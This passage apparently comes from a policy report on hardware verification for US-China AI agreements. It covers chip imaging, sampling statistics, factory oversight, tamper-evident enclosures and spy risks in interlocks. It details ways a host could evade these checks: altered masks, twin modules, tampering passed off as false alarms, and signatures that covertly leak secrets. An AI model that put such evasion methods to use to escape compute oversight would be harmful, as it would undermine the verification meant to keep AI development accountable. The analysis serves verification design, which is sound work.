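Imaging cannot detect copied keys. A module usually gets its private key after the chip leaves the production line, and an image of one chip cannot show whether someone recorded another chip's key. The inspector can use the design and the images to confirm that the chip creates its own key from its random number generator and has no way to export it. An inspector would still have to be present when the modules create their keys, or the states would have to use random numbers from both sides to create them. A host that had weakened the random number generator could work out the keys without being present.

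### The laboratory and the time required

Beijing would want to do all this in a laboratory it controls, because an American laboratory that prepared the samples or processed the images could substitute a clean chip or edit the pictures. Examining a small chip requires modest resources by the standards of the semiconductor industry. The 2023 team needed milling and etching equipment and an electron microscope, and Ruhr University Bochum suggests that a clean room and a microscope made for chips would improve the results. Dorschel and colleagues did their analysis on a laptop. For the 28 nm chip, it took about 23 hours of computing, 20 of them to locate the vias, and two to four hours of a person's time.

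A large accelerator measures about 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would take nearly three and a half years to photograph a single layer, and Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. The accelerator's smaller features would also require finer pictures.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to divide the work. An inspector could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, examine several copies of each layer at once to reduce noise, and use many electron beams on the same layer. They note that mask-writing machines already use about 260,000 beams each. With 100 microscopes, the time for one layer would fall to less than two weeks. However, the inspection would be expensive and would destroy many chips.

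They also suggest scanning only the security components. This favours putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip, which might be small enough to examine completely. The host would also be more willing to give up that chip than a leading accelerator, because a rival that took apart the accelerator could learn trade secrets. Baker and colleagues observe, however, that much of the intellectual property in leading accelerators has reportedly already been stolen. If the guarantee processor is a block inside the accelerator, the inspector would have to cut out or expose that block and still show that nothing around it can interfere with it.

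### Designing a chip that is easier to inspect

The states can make the inspector's task easier by choosing an older manufacturing process, because the cells are larger, photographs are clearer, and fewer cell types look alike. However, the chip will be bigger and slower and will use more power. In the 2023 experiment, the average cell at 90 nm took up about seven times the area of one at 28 nm. Some cell types can still look alike in an older process, as the identical pair in the 90 nm library shows, and using one does not help reveal changes in doping.

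An interlock that encrypts 800 gigabits a second and rechecks trillions of operations would probably need a modern manufacturing process. The states could put the keys, clock and rule-checking program on a small chip made with an older process, and the faster work on a second chip made with a newer one. The inspector would then know less about the second chip, which takes the measurements, than about the small chip, which signs them.

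An easier step is to avoid cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. The small processor became 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power, and its timing changed by 0.047%. A saboteur could still insert a forbidden cell, but it would not look like any cell in the approved design. The inspector could draw up the list of forbidden cells from the factory's cell library without photographing a chip. This protects against swaps within the library, but a factory could get around it by drawing its own cell to resemble an approved one.

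Dorschel and colleagues go further and suggest that manufacturers design libraries in which every cell has a visibly different pattern. They found no sign that the industry was moving in this direction on its own, since the cells in the newest library they examined looked the most alike. They suspect that the tighter spacing of newer processes forces cells into more regular patterns.

Regularity on a larger scale has the opposite effect. If a chip repeats a few types of cell or block many times, software can compare the copies and build a reliable picture of what each type should look like. In the 65 nm chip, the two most similar cell types appeared only three times and twice, too few for good averages. A design with fewer types of cell would avoid this problem but would need more cells overall. Comparing copies would not reveal a change the host had made in the same way to every copy, so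 the inspector would also need to compare them with the layout.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the configurable chips that nuclear specialists preferred for instruments built by the host, share this regularity because they consist largely of identical blocks. It is also hard to plant a trojan that targets the blocks used to count operations or check signatures, because the manufacturer does not know which ones those will be. The inspector could make this harder still by randomly choosing one of many functionally equivalent configurations shortly before loading it.

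For an FPGA, the last of the stage-by-stage comparisons that Brotz proposes is to check the configuration file against the netlist. The inspector can therefore do much of the checking on files instead of silicon. However, manufacturers often keep the format of these files secret, so the last comparison may require their help or extensive reverse engineering.

An FPGA needs more silicon and power than a custom chip for the same job and usually runs more slowly. An FPGA fast enough for an interlock would itself be a large, complicated chip, probably made with an advanced process. It would also contain fixed circuits that load the configuration, store keys and connect to other chips, and the factory knows where those circuits are. A trojan in the loading circuit could accept the approved file, report the correct hash and then run something else. The inspector would still have to examine the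 fixed circuits under a microscope, and would also have to make sure nobody loaded a new configuration after the inspection.

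## Random sampling and oversight of production

Examining a chip under an electron microscope destroys it, so Beijing cannot take apart the modules used in American data centres. It has to judge them by a sample of others from the same factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a small random share of the finished devices, for example one in a thousand, and continuously overseeing the factories.

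### The chance of catching an altered module

Suppose the host has altered *n* modules. The inspector picks each module with probability *p*, and an examination of an altered module finds the alteration with probability *q*. The chance that the inspector both picks a particular altered module and finds the alteration is *pq*, so the module escapes with probability 1 − *pq*. If each module's escape is independent of the others, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The inspector therefore catches at least one with probability

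1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the inspector samples one module in a thousand and the examination detects every alteration in the sample, the inspector has about a 10% chance of catching a host that altered 100 modules. The chance is 63% for 1,000 altered modules and 95% for 3,000. If the examination detects only half of the alterations in the sample, the chance for 1,000 modules falls to 39%. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula for a perfect examination, and the same 63%, but mistakenly label the formula as the probability that no altered device enters the sample.

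The inspector can also start from the share of modules that the host has altered. If it is 1%, each random pick has a 99% chance of being a clean module, and the chance that 299 picks are all clean is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. A sample of 299 modules therefore gives 95% confidence of including at least one altered module. If the share is 0.1%, the inspector needs 2,995. The size of the fleet makes almost no difference. A sample of 299 is enough for a fleet of 100,000 or ten million, and the inspector would still need about 258 for a fleet of 1,000.

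A larger fleet still helps a host that needs only a fixed number of altered modules, because those modules make up a smaller share of the fleet. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) contains a similar calculation for inspectors looking for chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Its example is a run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100s for a year. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, but about 6,000 a year from a stock of ten million.

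Examining one module in a thousand is also a lot of work, since a million modules would require 1,000 examinations. Puschner and colleagues' microscope needed 36 hours to photograph a 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about four years to photograph all 1,000 modules. Aarne and Petrie suggest reserving the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, for some of the sampled devices. But if inspectors image only one sampled module in ten, they would check only one module in 10,000 for changes that only imaging can reveal. If 1,000 modules had such a change, the chance of catching at least one would drop from 63% to about 10%.

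### When more samples add nothing

The formula treats each missed alteration as an independent chance event, such as a speck of dust hiding the altered cell. That is wrong if the factory's masks put the same change into every chip and the inspector's method cannot detect that kind of change. The inspector will then miss it in every chip, no matter how many are sampled.

The table shows how much this matters when one chip in a thousand is sampled. In the last two columns, the inspector has the same 50% chance of finding the alteration on any one chip examined. In the third column, each examination succeeds or fails independently. In the fourth, there is a 50% chance that the method cannot reveal this alteration on any chip.

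| Altered modules | Examination never fails | Examinations fail independently | Examinations all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

The last column never rises above 50%, however many modules the host alters or the inspector examines. If the host has altered every module through the masks, imaging one chip provides nearly all the evidence that imaging can, and imaging more mainly helps to rule out dust and debris. The inspector would do better to spend the money on another method that can reveal different kinds of change. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, likewise stress that random selection of nuclear instruments does not remove the need for a full examination.

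A host might instead use altered masks for only some of the wafers. The altered chips would then be clustered by wafer, which inspectors can exploit. Suppose that a factory makes a million small chips, 2,500 to a wafer. If inspectors pick each chip with a probability of one in a thousand, they have an 8% chance of picking none from a particular wafer. If they instead take one chip at random from every wafer, they need only 400 chips. They would have to do this before the factory mixes chips from different wafers, and the host could respond by using the altered mask on only part of a wafer.

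### A few modules altered after manufacture

Random sampling works badly against a host that alters a few modules by hand. If the host alters five modules and the inspector samples one in a thousand, the inspector has a 0.5% chance of catching any of them, even with perfect examinations. Raising this to 95% would mean examining, and therefore destroying, about 45% of all modules, which no state would accept.

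A weak test that leaves the modules intact is more useful here, because inspectors can apply it to all of them. If an infrared photograph or an electrical test had a 30% chance of exposing each altered module, testing the whole fleet would catch at least one of the five 83% of the time, again assuming independent failures. The test would catch none if the host had chosen an alteration that it cannot reveal.

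Sampling chips at the factory also cannot detect changes that the host makes later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes inspections for tampering at data centres and storage sites, including soon after production. Inspectors would choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, and the operator would have to present those chips. Visits would often be at random times and at short notice, and cameras could monitor the chips in storage and in transit.

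### Keeping hold of the chosen module

The host knows which modules it has altered, so if the inspector names one and the host has a day to deliver it, the host can hand over an unaltered copy instead. A host that could do this nine times out of ten would cut the chance of finding any of 1,000 altered modules from 63% to about 10%, even if the laboratory never made a mistake.

Shavit would have inspectors check that a chip's serial number matches the one they requested. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically and electronically. This is a good check on a company that buys its chips, but a host that makes chips can give the same number to two of them.

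American prosecutors described a cruder substitution in 2026, when they charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials, confirm that the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label. A state could get past the last two checks with a working duplicate that had never carried another label.

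An inspector could have the chosen module sign a new random number on the spot and another in the laboratory. A twin without the right private key would fail, but the host might have kept a copy of the key and loaded it into the twin. A safer approach is for inspectors to attend the draw, take the module away at once, and guard it until it reaches the laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues recommend building nuclear instruments from small parts that are easy to take home, but warn that very small parts are harder to keep track of. A guarantee processor could be small enough to hide in a closed hand.

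For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which a customer must send back particular chips at short notice. They rate the method as highly effective, although nobody uses it yet to verify export controls. In a treaty, a short deadline would give the host less time to prepare a twin, and the host would have even less if inspectors took the module in person. Remote video is a weaker substitute because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

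The host could also claim that a chosen module was lost or broken. To prevent this, the two states could require the host to declare all losses before each draw, and treat any other missing module as a failed inspection.

### A draw that neither side controls

If the host chose the sample, it would leave out the altered modules. Letting the inspector choose freely would solve that problem, but the inspector might keep asking for modules from a sensitive military laboratory, or time its requests to interrupt important work. A joint random draw protects both sides. They could adapt the exchange of hashes that two states might use to choose the constants in a cipher:

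1. The factory finishes a batch, and the host gives the inspector a numbered list of every module in it.
2. The two sides exchange long random numbers in the same way as before, sending the hashes first.
3. They add the two numbers and divide the sum by the number of modules on the list. The remainder identifies the chosen module.

For example, suppose the list has 1,000 modules, the host's number is 48,213 and the inspector's is 90,466. The sum is 138,679, which leaves a remainder of 679, so the inspector takes module 679. If either side picks its number at random and keeps it secret, every module is about equally likely to be chosen, whatever the other side does. (A remainder of 0 would mean module 1,000.)

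The real numbers would have to be much longer than these. Otherwise one side could calculate the hashes of all possible numbers, recognise the one it had received and adjust its own choice. The side that reveals its number last can work out the result first. The agreement should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection, or the host could back out whenever the draw picked an altered module. The list has to come before the draw because a host that knew the result in advance could make sure the selected modules were clean.

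### Watching the factory

Sampling finds alterations in finished modules, while oversight of production is meant to stop the host from making those alterations. Aarne and Petrie write that either an international body or the rival states themselves could oversee production. The table lists their main proposals, the gap each would close, and what a host that owns the factory might still try.

| Proposal | Gap it closes | What the host might still try |
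|---|---|---|
| Machines that make only the approved design unless an overseer authorises a change | A separate production run with altered masks | Tamper with the lock on its own machines |
| Cameras, access controls and resident observers from each major bloc | Changes and swaps between inspections | Disguise a change as routine work |
| Tests by a party other than the manufacturer, at a randomly assigned site | A tester that knowingly passes altered chips | Add a hidden switch that the tests do not activate |
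| Tamper-evident packaging between sites | Swaps and diversion during transport | Defeat the packaging |
| Random assignment of modules to customers | Delivery of an altered batch to a buyer who knows about it | Coordinate the buyers |
| Authorised penetration tests | Weaknesses in the oversight itself | Use an attack that the testers did not try |
| A registry of modules | Modules that inspectors cannot choose because nobody listed them | Make modules off the books |

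Aarne and Petrie suggest having one observer from each major bloc on site at all times. A bloc would need about five people to fill one post around the clock, and it would need posts at the factory, the testing sites and wherever the modules receive their keys. A host would probably find it easier to admit foreign observers to a line that makes only modules than to one that also makes its best accelerators.

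An observer cannot tell what a machine is doing to a transistor, but inspectors could compare the masks with the layout, as chip companies already do to look for defects. Inspectors could also keep the masks under joint seal between uses. A factory normally needs an altered mask to change the doping of selected transistors, so the check could reveal a change that is very hard to see in the finished chip. It would not reveal a change to the machines' settings that affected every transistor on the wafer.

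Measurements that factories take during production might help with that. At a workshop described by NIST (2026), a speaker from IBM presented a method that uses such data to detect malicious tampering without damaging the chips. If the host owns the factory, the inspector would also need evidence that the measurements were genuine, which an observer could provide by repeating some of them with trusted equipment.

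Some of the proposals are much weaker when the manufacturer is the state under inspection. Aarne and Petrie want factory staff checked for connections to intelligence agencies. This might expose a spy in an honest factory, but a government that controls the factory can give its managers orders. Randomly assigning modules to customers has a similar problem. If all the American modules go to American data centres, the US government could trace the altered ones and bring them together, although a registry that recorded every move would make this harder to hide.

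Separate testing helps only if the host does not control all the testing sites. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body or several member states do the tests, and that chips from each production line go to sites chosen at random, so the host could not send its altered chips to a friendly tester.

They would also pay groups of specialists, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise production, and give independent researchers randomly selected devices to attack. These tests would have to cover procedures as well as equipment. Johnston and Warner (2020), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, report from their work at Argonne National Laboratory that they frequently find procedures that look secure but do little to stop a malicious adversary, including in international nuclear safeguards. A useful test would have a team slip altered modules into a batch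 to see whether the inspectors find them. The inspector's own specialists should run some of these tests, because the host's specialists have a reason to conceal the best attack they find.

### The registry

Inspectors can draw a random sample only from modules they know about. Aarne and Petrie's registry would therefore list every module, AI chips without modules, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each. For a module, they would check that the registered owner still had it and that it showed no signs of tampering.

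A host could make extra modules and leave them off the list. To prevent this, observers could count the wafers going into production and multiply by the number of chips on each. The total should equal the number of listed modules plus the number of rejects. The host could still hide working chips among the rejects. If a factory made a million chips and declared a tenth of them faulty, 100,000 chips would be left off the list. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch the factory destroy them. For modules that fail later, Aarne and Petrie suggest destruction at a trusted facility.

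They also suggest that modules record when they are switched on and off, so that the host has to explain any gap in which it might have tampered with them. This would catch a host that opened a properly built module, but if the host had altered the module in the factory, the record could be false too.

Paper records are easier to falsify than a count of wafers. Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, from the manufacturer to the final data centre. They think that, on its own, this would be useful only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, since documents can be forged. A state that makes its own modules could forge matching papers for every stage.

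### Whether production would be the weakest link

Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. An attacker would have to alter several machines without the observers noticing, add backdoors to particular batches, rig the random assignment so that those batches went to a testing site it controlled, and then hope the final sample missed them. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips.

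This argument is good when the attacker has to work around the factory's owner and can reach only some batches. A host that owns the factory could alter the masks for all its modules. It would not matter which batch went to which tester or customer, because every module would contain the change and ordinary tests would not activate it. The host would then have to deceive only the people who check the masks and the laboratory that examines the finished chips. Aarne and Petrie do not estimate how likely either is to miss a well-designed change.

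Their conclusion is more convincing if the host needs only a few altered modules. Sampling would be unlikely to catch these wherever the host altered them, and altering them would probably be easier in its own data centre than in a factory full of foreign observers. But if the host needs to compromise every module, no other physical attack would do so at as little cost as tampering during production. Production could then still be the weakest link unless the inspector had good evidence that its mask checks and examinations work.

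There is little such evidence so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of factories and data centres as deployable now but labour-intensive. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge the strictest level of AI auditing, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The two states could test the claim directly by having one team try to get altered modules through a working production line while another team ran the mask checks, the random draw and the laboratory tests.

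## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

Once China's tests have shown that an American factory built its modules correctly, the modules spend years in American data centres, where technicians can reach them at any hour and Chinese inspectors visit only occasionally. Someone could open a module to copy its private key, disconnect it from the accelerator or feed it false data. The secure enclosure has to prevent this or at least reveal it to inspectors.

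Existing commercial products do not solve the problem of physical tampering. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of commercial confidential computing, which runs computations inside trusted execution environments. Petrie and Aarne had noted that Nvidia did not claim its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls tamper protection essential for every component of such a system.

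### Which agreements need which enclosure

Tampering with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering as it happens and erases keys or disables the chip.

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the module only reports. Inspectors who found that the host had opened many modules would stop trusting those modules' reports and treat the discovery as a violation. Evidence of tampering is no use against a state that has openly left the agreement, so a module that enforces rules needs an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in.

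A promise that no copy of an AI model gets out also requires the module to respond to tampering, because evidence found a month later would come too late to prevent the copying. It would have to erase the keys that protect the model, but it would not have to destroy the accelerator.

Tamper-evident enclosures are probably quicker to build, since they may need neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a project to produce one for existing data centres within one to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to five years for tamper-proof chips and rates their feasibility as medium.

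### Sensing an intrusion

The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine pattern of wire embedded in the enclosure's walls. A circuit inside measures the wire's resistance, which changes if someone cuts the wire or connects two parts of it. The circuit can also measure capacitance, the wire's ability to hold an electric charge, which can change even if the wire stays intact.

Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one.

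Meshes are expensive to make and nobody can open and reseal them. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tests an alternative that can protect a whole server. One antenna inside a metal case sends radio waves and another receives them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a foreign object changes the received signal.

The researchers measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. At each frequency, they compared the current strength *b* with a reference strength *a* recorded when the case was known to be untouched. Their measure of the difference simplifies to

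(*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²)

This value is 0 if nothing has changed, about 0.005 if the signal is 10% stronger, and 0.2 if it has doubled. The system averages the value over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

A robot then pushed metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they were at least 16 mm inside. A working server was harder to protect because its fans and changing temperature also affected the signal. The researchers therefore recorded 300 measurements under normal conditions and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. They reported that over the next ten days the system reliably detected needles 1 mm thick pushed 40 mm into the server, although readings with and without a needle sometimes overlapped slightly.

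The antennas did not cover the whole server. Of the 170 holes the robot could use, the long test included 117 in the area with good coverage. Staat and colleagues also expect the underside of the main circuit board to be poorly protected. The system was also slow. It averaged ten readings of about a quarter of a second each, whereas Petrie and Aarne want active sensors to respond in closer to a millisecond.

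Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not work out how to cancel the effect of an intrusion. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption because a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, to change the radio signal's path in ways an attacker could not predict. The panel is useful against a host that built the enclosure, provided the host cannot predict the settings.

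In their experiments, detection also depended heavily on bandwidth and reflector settings. With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions tested. With only 20 megahertz, which would interfere less with other radio equipment, it missed the needle at 77% of them. At one frequency, the share of misses ranged from 36% to 70% depending on the reflector settings.

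### Protection when the power is off

An attacker could try to disable active sensors by unplugging the module. A battery can keep them running, but if it fails, there is no record of what happened while the sensors were off. Staat and colleagues therefore treat even a brief loss of power to the sensors as a loss of integrity. In a data centre with a hundred thousand modules, somebody would have to make sure none of the batteries ran down.

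A physical unclonable function, or PUF, can avoid the need for a battery. It turns small, accidental differences between manufactured objects into a secret key. The module could measure the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh each time it starts, calculate the key from the results and use it to decrypt its other secrets. If someone had drilled through the mesh, the measurements would differ, so the module would calculate the wrong key and could not decrypt the secrets.

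This protects the module while it is off, but Petrie and Aarne write that calculating the key may take seconds, so a running module still needs active sensors. They add that an attacker might read the key from the chip's circuits while the module is using it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

A PUF is also a weak way to disable an accelerator permanently. The designers could encrypt the firmware that the accelerator needs, but one employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy. A state could then use that copy on every accelerator it had opened.

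### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator physically. The table compares them with erasing the module's private key.

| Response | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the private key | The module can no longer sign reports | The accelerator may still work |
| Release stored electricity | Capacitors apply a damaging voltage to the chip | The circuit must reach parts that the chip cannot work without |
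| Set antifuses | One-time switches throughout the chip change permanently and stop it from working | The manufacturer has to design them into the chip |
| Burn the chip | An electrical pulse ignites a reactive material on its surface | Experimental |

The capacitors are the easiest to add to existing accelerators. If the module only erases its keys, inspectors also need to learn that this has happened. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each module regularly send a signal that all is well, so inspectors can investigate any module that stops sending it.

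### Evidence from existing devices and seals

The best commercial enclosures protect cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations. Level 4, the highest level of the FIPS 140 standard, requires a device to detect and respond to physical attacks. IBM's 4758 plug-in card was the first product to reach Level 4, according to Tech Monitor. IBM said the card would erase its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

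Staat and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found the 4758 provided good security against physical attacks. Researchers later extracted a key from one, but they did so by exploiting a flaw in its software, which an enclosure does not protect against.

More recent certificates give only limited evidence about how well a device would resist a state. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates particular hardware and firmware versions of IBM's 4770 at overall level 4, but marks the mitigation of attacks outside the standard's tests as "N/A". NIST's *Certificate #3932* covers Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, an enclosure that erases its secrets after physical tampering. Neither certificate addresses a manufacturer that wants its own enclosure to fail.

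The number of current level 4 certificates may also have fallen since Petrie and Aarne counted four devices in 2025. The IBM certificate was due to expire on 21 September 2026, when all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard were to move to historical status, according to the security company Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. This administrative change does not mean that anyone has broken the devices. Private Machines had a successor, ENFORCER R2, awaiting review under the newer standard in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025).

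Seals are simpler but have a worse record. Roger Johnston and colleagues tested seals at Los Alamos and found that practised people could quickly defeat many of them with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne cite this work as a warning about some Cold War seals. They still think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing, especially if inspectors combined several types of protection.

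Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that states can probably do it. They cannot estimate how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured. They expect that verification based on chips and attached devices can be circumvented until there is substantial progress on this and other research problems.

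The effort needed to compromise each module is unknown, which matters most for a cap on large training runs. To hide nine-tenths of a run on 16,000 accelerators, a host might have to compromise 14,400 modules. If each took a skilled team a full day, ten teams would need almost four years. If the host knew a weakness that let one team open a module in five minutes, that team could finish in 50 days of continuous work.

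### Getting the heat out

An accelerator that gives off 1,200 watts needs constant cooling, which a sealed wall would impede. Designers could put the wall between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but the wall would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. They could instead put the plate inside the enclosure and find a way to carry the heat through the wall.

An air-cooled enclosure needs openings in its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. Radio sensors could check for changes to the foam's shape.

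With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar protective layer. The designers could also keep one loop of liquid permanently inside and use a heat exchanger at the wall to transfer its heat to a second loop. This would leave an attacker no pipe to follow inside, but the exchanger would be another part that could leak or fail.

### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Accelerators and the equipment around them break down often enough to make permanent enclosures a problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems, which is at most about 360, or nearly seven a day. The run dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer equipment may fail at a different rate.

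The table applies the same upper limit to enclosures of different sizes, using the layout of Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

| Enclosure around | Heat from accelerators | Hardware problems a year, at most | Accelerators exposed by one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1.2 kilowatts | 0.15 | 1 |
| A tray of 4 | 4.8 kilowatts | 0.6 | 4 |
| A rack of 72 | 86 kilowatts | 11 | 72 |

Technicians could fix many of these problems without opening an enclosure, by restarting a machine or replacing an external cable. But a sealed rack would need either regular repairs or spare accelerators. If 5% of accelerators failed permanently each year, a rack of 72 would lose about 13 in four years.

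Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in an NVL72 than in Google's TPU systems. Every accelerator in an NVL72 connects to central switches, while those in the TPU systems form a grid, so a failed accelerator disrupts routes through the grid.

Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they need not fit closely around one model of chip. A standard rack-sized enclosure might suit several generations of hardware. An enclosure around a single chip would be harder to design but could be added early in the supply chain. An attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the circuits inside it. Petrie and Aarne favour combining layers, since a larger enclosure would make it harder to get such equipment near the chip.

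Repairs also give the host a reason to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that prevent technicians from using a repair to disguise tampering. Radio sensing allows for repairs because the operator can close the case afterwards and record a new reference, but a host that did this alone could alter the module first and record the altered state as normal. An inspector would have to watch the repair, or the host would have to replace the whole sealed unit.

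### False alarms

A sensitive enclosure is more likely to react to a fan, a voltage change or a rough delivery. IBM (2021) describes the level 4 module in its 4769 card as responding to voltage and temperature as well as physical access, so a fault in a building's power or cooling could conceivably trigger the same response as an attack. Staat and colleagues warn that false alarms can shut systems down or permanently disable devices.

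A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms in a large cluster. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm in 100 years, a cluster of 16,000 would have about 160 a year. If each alarm permanently disabled the accelerator inside, the owner would lose one every two or three days. Rack-sized enclosures would give fewer alarms, but each one could disable 72 accelerators.

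False alarms can also hide tampering. The yearly number of false alarms would vary by about 13 through chance alone, so inspectors would have no statistical reason to notice five more. A host could open five modules to learn how to defeat the enclosure, lose their contents, and report the losses as accidents.

The states could reduce the damage from false alarms by having the module erase its keys after any alarm but disable the accelerator only if several sensors detected tampering. This would make it easier to recover from a false alarm, but it would give an attacker more opportunities to avoid having the accelerator disabled. Inspectors would have to confirm that the alarm was false before anyone installed new keys.

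### When the enclosure also keeps the inspector out

An enclosure responds the same way to inspectors as to attackers, so Beijing's inspectors would trigger its tamper response if they opened a module in service to check whether it still matches the one they examined earlier. An access code that let inspectors in safely would be dangerous, because the host that built the enclosure might have kept a copy of the code.

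The module's response to tampering determines how much evidence survives. If the module only erases its keys, inspectors can still take the chip apart, which would destroy it anyway, and compare its circuits with the layout. However, they can no longer check whether its private key belonged to a registered module. Burning the chip or sending a damaging voltage through it may also destroy the altered circuit that the inspectors were looking for.

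If inspectors chose an altered module, the host could deliberately set off its sensors and blame an accident. The states could make this less useful by designing the response to disable the accelerator but leave the guarantee processor's circuits intact. They could also count a module that fails after selection as a failed inspection, just as they would a missing one.

A host that built the enclosure knows where the mesh is thinnest, how large a change the sensors ignore and which places the antennas cover poorly. It can practise defeating the enclosure on as many copies as it likes. It may also have planted a weakness that only it knows about, in which case the enclosure would still work normally against everyone else.

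The host may also control the measurements the enclosure relies on. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues assume that someone records the reference signal in a trusted environment, but Beijing would not trust an American factory. If the enclosure uses a PUF, a factory that measured each mesh might be able to calculate the key and keep a copy. It could then open the module, which would destroy the key as intended, and load the saved copy into a replacement. Inspectors would therefore want to be present when each enclosure takes its first measurements, or to have a rival bloc make the enclosure.

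### Checking modules in service

The main answer to these problems is for inspectors to test modules that they can destroy. Aarne and Petrie want testers to attack some of the randomly sampled devices and confirm that the self-disablement mechanism works. A weakness in the shared design will be in every sample, so inspectors need only enough copies to try different attacks. They may still miss an attack that the host has kept secret.

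Inspectors need ways to check modules in service without opening them. Aarne and Petrie propose supplementing random inspections of registered modules with tamper-resistant cameras that a trusted party installs. The cameras would have to show whether anyone touched the equipment without revealing what it was computing. Data centres usually have cameras already, but inspectors could not rely on footage from a system that only the host controlled.

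The modules' power-off logs would help inspectors decide where to look, and they could check the host's explanation of any gap against camera footage and repair records. Because the logs may be false, inspectors could also compare the enclosure's electrical or radio response with measurements taken when it entered service, if the design let them connect their own instruments.

A host that wanted to open thousands of modules would have to defeat the enclosures and cameras, explain or conceal the interruptions, and hope that no inspector arrived during the work. These checks therefore make large-scale tampering difficult even if each enclosure is imperfect. They are much weaker against a host that needs to open only one module to remove an AI model, because it could choose the time and place and pass off the interruption as an ordinary repair.

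## Modules built by the inspector, by both sides or by neither

If Chinese factories made the modules for American data centres, China would have much less reason to search them for hidden circuits, but the United States would have to search them. An interlock reads all data entering or leaving an accelerator and can block it, so China would be well placed to use interlocks it had built to spy on American AI models or shut down American data centres.

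Keeping the module off the internet would not fully prevent spying, because the module still has to send signed reports to Beijing. Many signature methods use a new random number each time, so the same report can have many valid signatures. A rigged module could keep drawing random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of a secret, which would take 256 attempts on average. If the module first scrambled the secret with a code known only to Beijing, the signature would look like any other.

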